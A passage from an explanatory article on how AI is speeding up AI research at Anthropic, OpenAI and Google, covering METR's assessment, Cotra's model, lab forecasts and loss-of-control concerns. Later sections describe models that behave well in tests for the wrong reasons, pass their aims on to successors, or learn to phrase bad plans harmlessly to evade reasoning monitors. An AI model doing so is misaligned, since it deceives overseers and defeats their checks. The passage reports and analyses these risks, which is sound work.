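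Sources disagree somewhat about how independent the assessment was. Salvaggio says that Anthropic commissioned it and that METR is close to the industry it monitors. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic was about to go public and hoped for a $1.4 trillion valuation, so it stood to gain from a finding of fast progress. Even so, an assessment by an outside team with access to internal data is better evidence than an executive's interview.

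### From faster researchers to faster progress

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. AI mainly speeds up the search for methods, which needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers' work. In a simplified version of Cotra's model, both sources contributed equally to the old pace, and work and experiments matter equally in the search. Making the work *L* times as fast then speeds up the search by only √*L*, and progress as a whole runs

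(√*L* + 1) / 2

times as fast. To double progress, *L* has to be 9.

Cotra allows for other assumptions and gets a range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need increasing help to keep up the new pace. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which by the formula would make progress 2.2 times as fast. That is close to METR's result, but the staff figure is a rough impression and the model leaves out a great deal.

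Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" only for the closed loop. "We are not there yet," the company writes in *When AI builds itself*. Its agents can run code and hand over hours of work to other agents, but it dates the next stage, "Closing the loop", as "20XX?". By that definition, METR measured AI-assisted development, which METR estimates can already speed up progress a great deal.

Google's finding of no significant acceleration and METR's estimate for Anthropic could both be right. The two companies used different indexes, and Google did not define "significant" with a number. Google had also started late on coding. If Brin was right that good coding models drive self-improvement, a lab that had them earlier should speed up first.

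### OpenAI's three days of work

In September 2026, OpenAI said its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*. This is also AI-assisted development, since the researchers still work alongside the agents.

A day of an agent's work is hard to value, because the agent might spend it on an experiment that no researcher would have bothered to run, or on one that would have taken a person a week. If a day of agent work were worth as much as a day of human work, each researcher's output would quadruple. By the formula above, progress would then be 1.5 times as fast. The true effect would be smaller if agents mostly did routine jobs while researchers were still busy with the decisions that delay the rest of the work.

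OpenAI's figure is self-reported and measures effort rather than results. It is more like Anthropic's count of code than like METR's estimate.

### The Gladstone interviews

Gladstone AI, a company that studies security risks from AI, asked people inside AI labs, including Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, when recursive self-improvement would begin. In its October report, the majority forecast was within 3 to 12 months, or roughly between January and October 2027. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) described a mid-October report, apparently the same one, as a rare look at how the labs are trying to build self-improving AI.

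Interviews with researchers can reveal things that outsiders can't see in public models, because researchers use unreleased models every day and know where these still fail. If most of them expect a change soon, that is a reason to take the possibility seriously.

The size of the majority is harder to interpret. If 12 of 20 people gave this answer, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 78%, assuming a random sample. But people who agree to an interview about self-improving AI may be more worried or more excited than their colleagues. Researchers at the same lab also see the same internal forecasts, so 20 interviews at three labs may reflect far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

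The forecast also depends on what each researcher counts as the start of RSI. Judging by accounts of Kavukcuoglu's podcast, Google had already started by November if the standard is a loose one, such as agents choosing their own experiments.

Staff are not always good judges of their own work with AI, either. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

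These problems don't necessarily mean the forecast is too early. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. Mowshowitz also quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended a trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year. That is slightly later than the Gladstone majority expected, if they meant the closed loop. Kavukcuoglu, who called the closed loop far off, may expect it later still.

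### Why researchers fear losing control

The warnings grew stronger in September 2026. In *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Huamani and Ortutay connect the interest in RSI to concern about AI escaping human control. Kahn reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called AI an "alien mind" and said he hoped for a slowdown, even as his company laid out its progress towards RSI.

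Part of the argument dates to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of these activities, it could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio, who quotes Good, is sceptical of linking this idea to models that write more code, and asks what the "self" in self-improvement is. The question is fair for current systems, because what improves is a company's whole process of people, models and chips.

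Good's argument is about speed, and the fear of losing control depends on further steps. Developers can't read a model's aims directly from its parameters, so they judge it by its behaviour, and a model may behave well in tests for the wrong reasons. If such a model also helps to train its successor, it can pass on its aims, on purpose or by accident. After a few rounds, people may be relying on models to check whether the models are safe.

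Cotra argues that acceleration in AI development could compound, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. The extrapolation could fail if labs run short of chips for experiments or if good ideas become too hard to find. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

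### How the labs reply

Besides promising human supervision, Google's answer is to keep the agents' reasoning readable. Before an agent acts, it writes out its reasoning in ordinary language so that people can inspect the plan. According to Faisal, Kavukcuoglu said that Google DeepMind deliberately doesn't reward this reasoning during training. If training rewarded reasoning that looked good, an agent with a bad plan could learn to describe it in harmless terms. Even without that reward, an agent may not write down everything that affects its decision, and the method only works if a person or another reliable system reads the plans.

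Anthropic agrees with its critics about the danger, warning in *When AI builds itself* that full RSI might increase the risk of people losing control and would make it much more important to secure, monitor and shape AI systems. It has also set a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has.

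METR raised a similar doubt about an earlier judgement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That threshold gives people time to prepare only if the company recognises when its models have crossed it. METR could question this judgement only because Anthropic had shared private data.

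Pachocki's hope for a slowdown is the most direct response to the fear, but OpenAI would find it hard to slow down alone. If it paused while its rivals carried on, it would lose customers and researchers, and someone else would build the most advanced models. Google and Anthropic face the same problem. This helps explain why senior people at all three companies asked the US government to support international work on controlling the pace of development, while their companies kept using their models to build the next ones.
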